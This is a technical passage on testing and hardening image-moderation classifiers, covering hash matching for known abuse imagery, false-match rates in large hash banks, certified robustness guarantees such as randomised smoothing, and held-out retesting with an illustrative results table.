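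Training a model on its own majority answers can make it less accurate. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its most common answers about charts, its pooled accuracy fell in all five runs. It dropped by 3.6 to 21.2 points on the types of chart used in training and by 10.4 to 27.2 points on other types, even though agreement on those other types rose. If a model is wrong in six of eight renderings, this method trains it to be wrong in all eight. The researchers note that a related method had improved results on natural images, so the outcome may depend on how often the majority answer is right before training.

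The penalty therefore suits a classifier that usually gives the right verdict but gets a few renderings wrong. The training data should also include labelled must-change pairs, such as an announcement with and without its "CANCELLED" stamp, so that the classifier doesn't learn to keep the same verdict when a change in content should alter it.

### Matching images that reviewers have already judged

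For reposts, the system can use hash matching to look up the earlier decision instead of judging the picture again. UK rules increasingly require this for child sexual abuse material. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stricter measures in November. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's notice *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*, the measures extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services.

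Matching works well only if the system finds altered copies without also matching unrelated pictures. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) compares 21 ways of fingerprinting images, including perceptual hashes such as PDQ and neural networks trained to detect copies. With match thresholds set to allow about one false match in ten million comparisons, the best method found 75.5% of altered images, and the best one licensed for commercial use found 65.0%.

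One in ten million sounds safe, but the software compares each upload with every image in the bank. If q is the false-match rate for one comparison and N is the number of banked images, the chance that an unrelated upload matches something is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

assuming independent comparisons. With 10,000 banked images, about 1,000 of every million unrelated uploads would match by mistake. With a million banked images, about 95,000 would. Keeping the number at 1,000 would require a false-match rate of about one in a billion, and the stricter threshold would miss more altered copies.

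In Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests, most false matches involved near-identical pictures from a product catalogue. An operator should therefore test the bank on uploads that share a layout, such as screenshots of one app.

Changes that nobody can see may also break a match. Adding an invisible watermark moved 62.0% of images past the match threshold of ISCC, an open standard for fingerprints. The fingerprints also need protection. Other researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from PDQ hashes, so a leaked bank of hashes could expose the people in the pictures it was meant to suppress.

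Developers can train matching systems, like classifiers, on varied renderings. Papadakis and Addicam treated each training image as its own class and taught networks to recognise altered copies of it, including copies in screenshots and meme formats. They came second in one track of a 2021 competition with an average precision of 0.59, where 1 is perfect. Correcting for pictures that resemble many others had raised their score from 0.53.

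### Guarantees for limited changes

A developer can prove that a few simple transformations won't change the verdict. Suppose the system converts every upload to greyscale before classifying it. A colour picture and its greyscale copy then produce the same input, so a deterministic classifier must give them the same verdict. However, the classifier loses all information about colour, and the guarantee fails if someone recompresses the copy, because the pixels no longer match exactly.

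Averaging can provide a guarantee as well. Let R turn an image by 90 degrees, and let s be the classifier's score. The average

F(x) = [s(x) + s(Rx) + s(R²x) + s(R³x)] / 4

stays the same when someone turns the picture by a quarter, because turning it only changes the order of the four scores. But suppose an announcement scores 0.9 upright and 0.3 in each of the other positions. The average is 0.45, so with a threshold of 0.50 the system allows the announcement whichever way up it is. The proof guarantees a stable verdict, and in this case the verdict is wrong.

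*Randomised smoothing* gives guarantees for small pixel changes. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the majority verdict. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that verdict, no change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 give R = 0.58. Spread evenly over a colour image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, that is less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. Ordinary recompression changes pixels far more than that, and a new font or layout lies well outside the guarantee.

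Widening the range of a guarantee isn't always an improvement either, because the proof can then cover changes that turn one digit into another, as the experiments with handwritten digits showed. Guarantees therefore suit transformations that a developer can define exactly and that never change the meaning, while the others on the list need testing.

### Retesting on new content and new renderings

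A repaired classifier will usually do well on the images that led to the repair. To find out whether it has only memorised them, the tester needs content and transformations that weren't used in training. All renderings of one seed item should stay on the same side of the train-test split, and so should all memes made from one template. Transformations should be held out by family, because a slightly different blur is hardly a new test for a classifier trained on one kind of blur.

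Published tests often don't hold out whole categories. Li and colleagues tested their trained model on new pictures of the same types as those in the training half. Aggarwal and colleagues describe their nine changes as unseen by the model, although their contrastive training also used blur and random noise. Holding out whole categories can reveal much larger problems. For example, the self-trained chart model lost more accuracy on unfamiliar types of chart.

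Suppose a developer trains the picnic classifier on announcements in brush script and other decorative fonts. The tester runs the old and new versions on four sets of held-out images, with these invented results:

| Held-out test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New announcements in the decorative fonts: missed | 40% | 4% |
| New announcements in handwriting or photographed at an angle: missed | 38% | 33% |
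| Permitted sentences in the decorative fonts: wrongly flagged | 2% | 9% |
| An announcement and its "CANCELLED" copy: both verdicts right | 50% | 31% |

The first row shows a large improvement, but the second shows that little of it carries over to other renderings. The rise in false alarms suggests that the classifier now treats a decorative font as evidence of a picnic, and the last row shows that it has become worse at detecting cancellations. The developer could add permitted sentences and cancelled announcements in the same fonts to the training data and retrain the classifier.

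The tester should set limits for every row before seeing the results, and include enough harmless images to detect an increase that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 1.0% to 1.5%, the tester needs about 7,700 harmless images for each version if each is run on a different set. Running both versions on the same images can reduce that number considerably.

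Each round of repairs also makes the held-out score less reliable. A developer who tries ten repairs and keeps the one with the best held-out score has started fitting the system to the held-out images. The tester should therefore keep a final set of images that nobody uses until the developer has chosen a repair.
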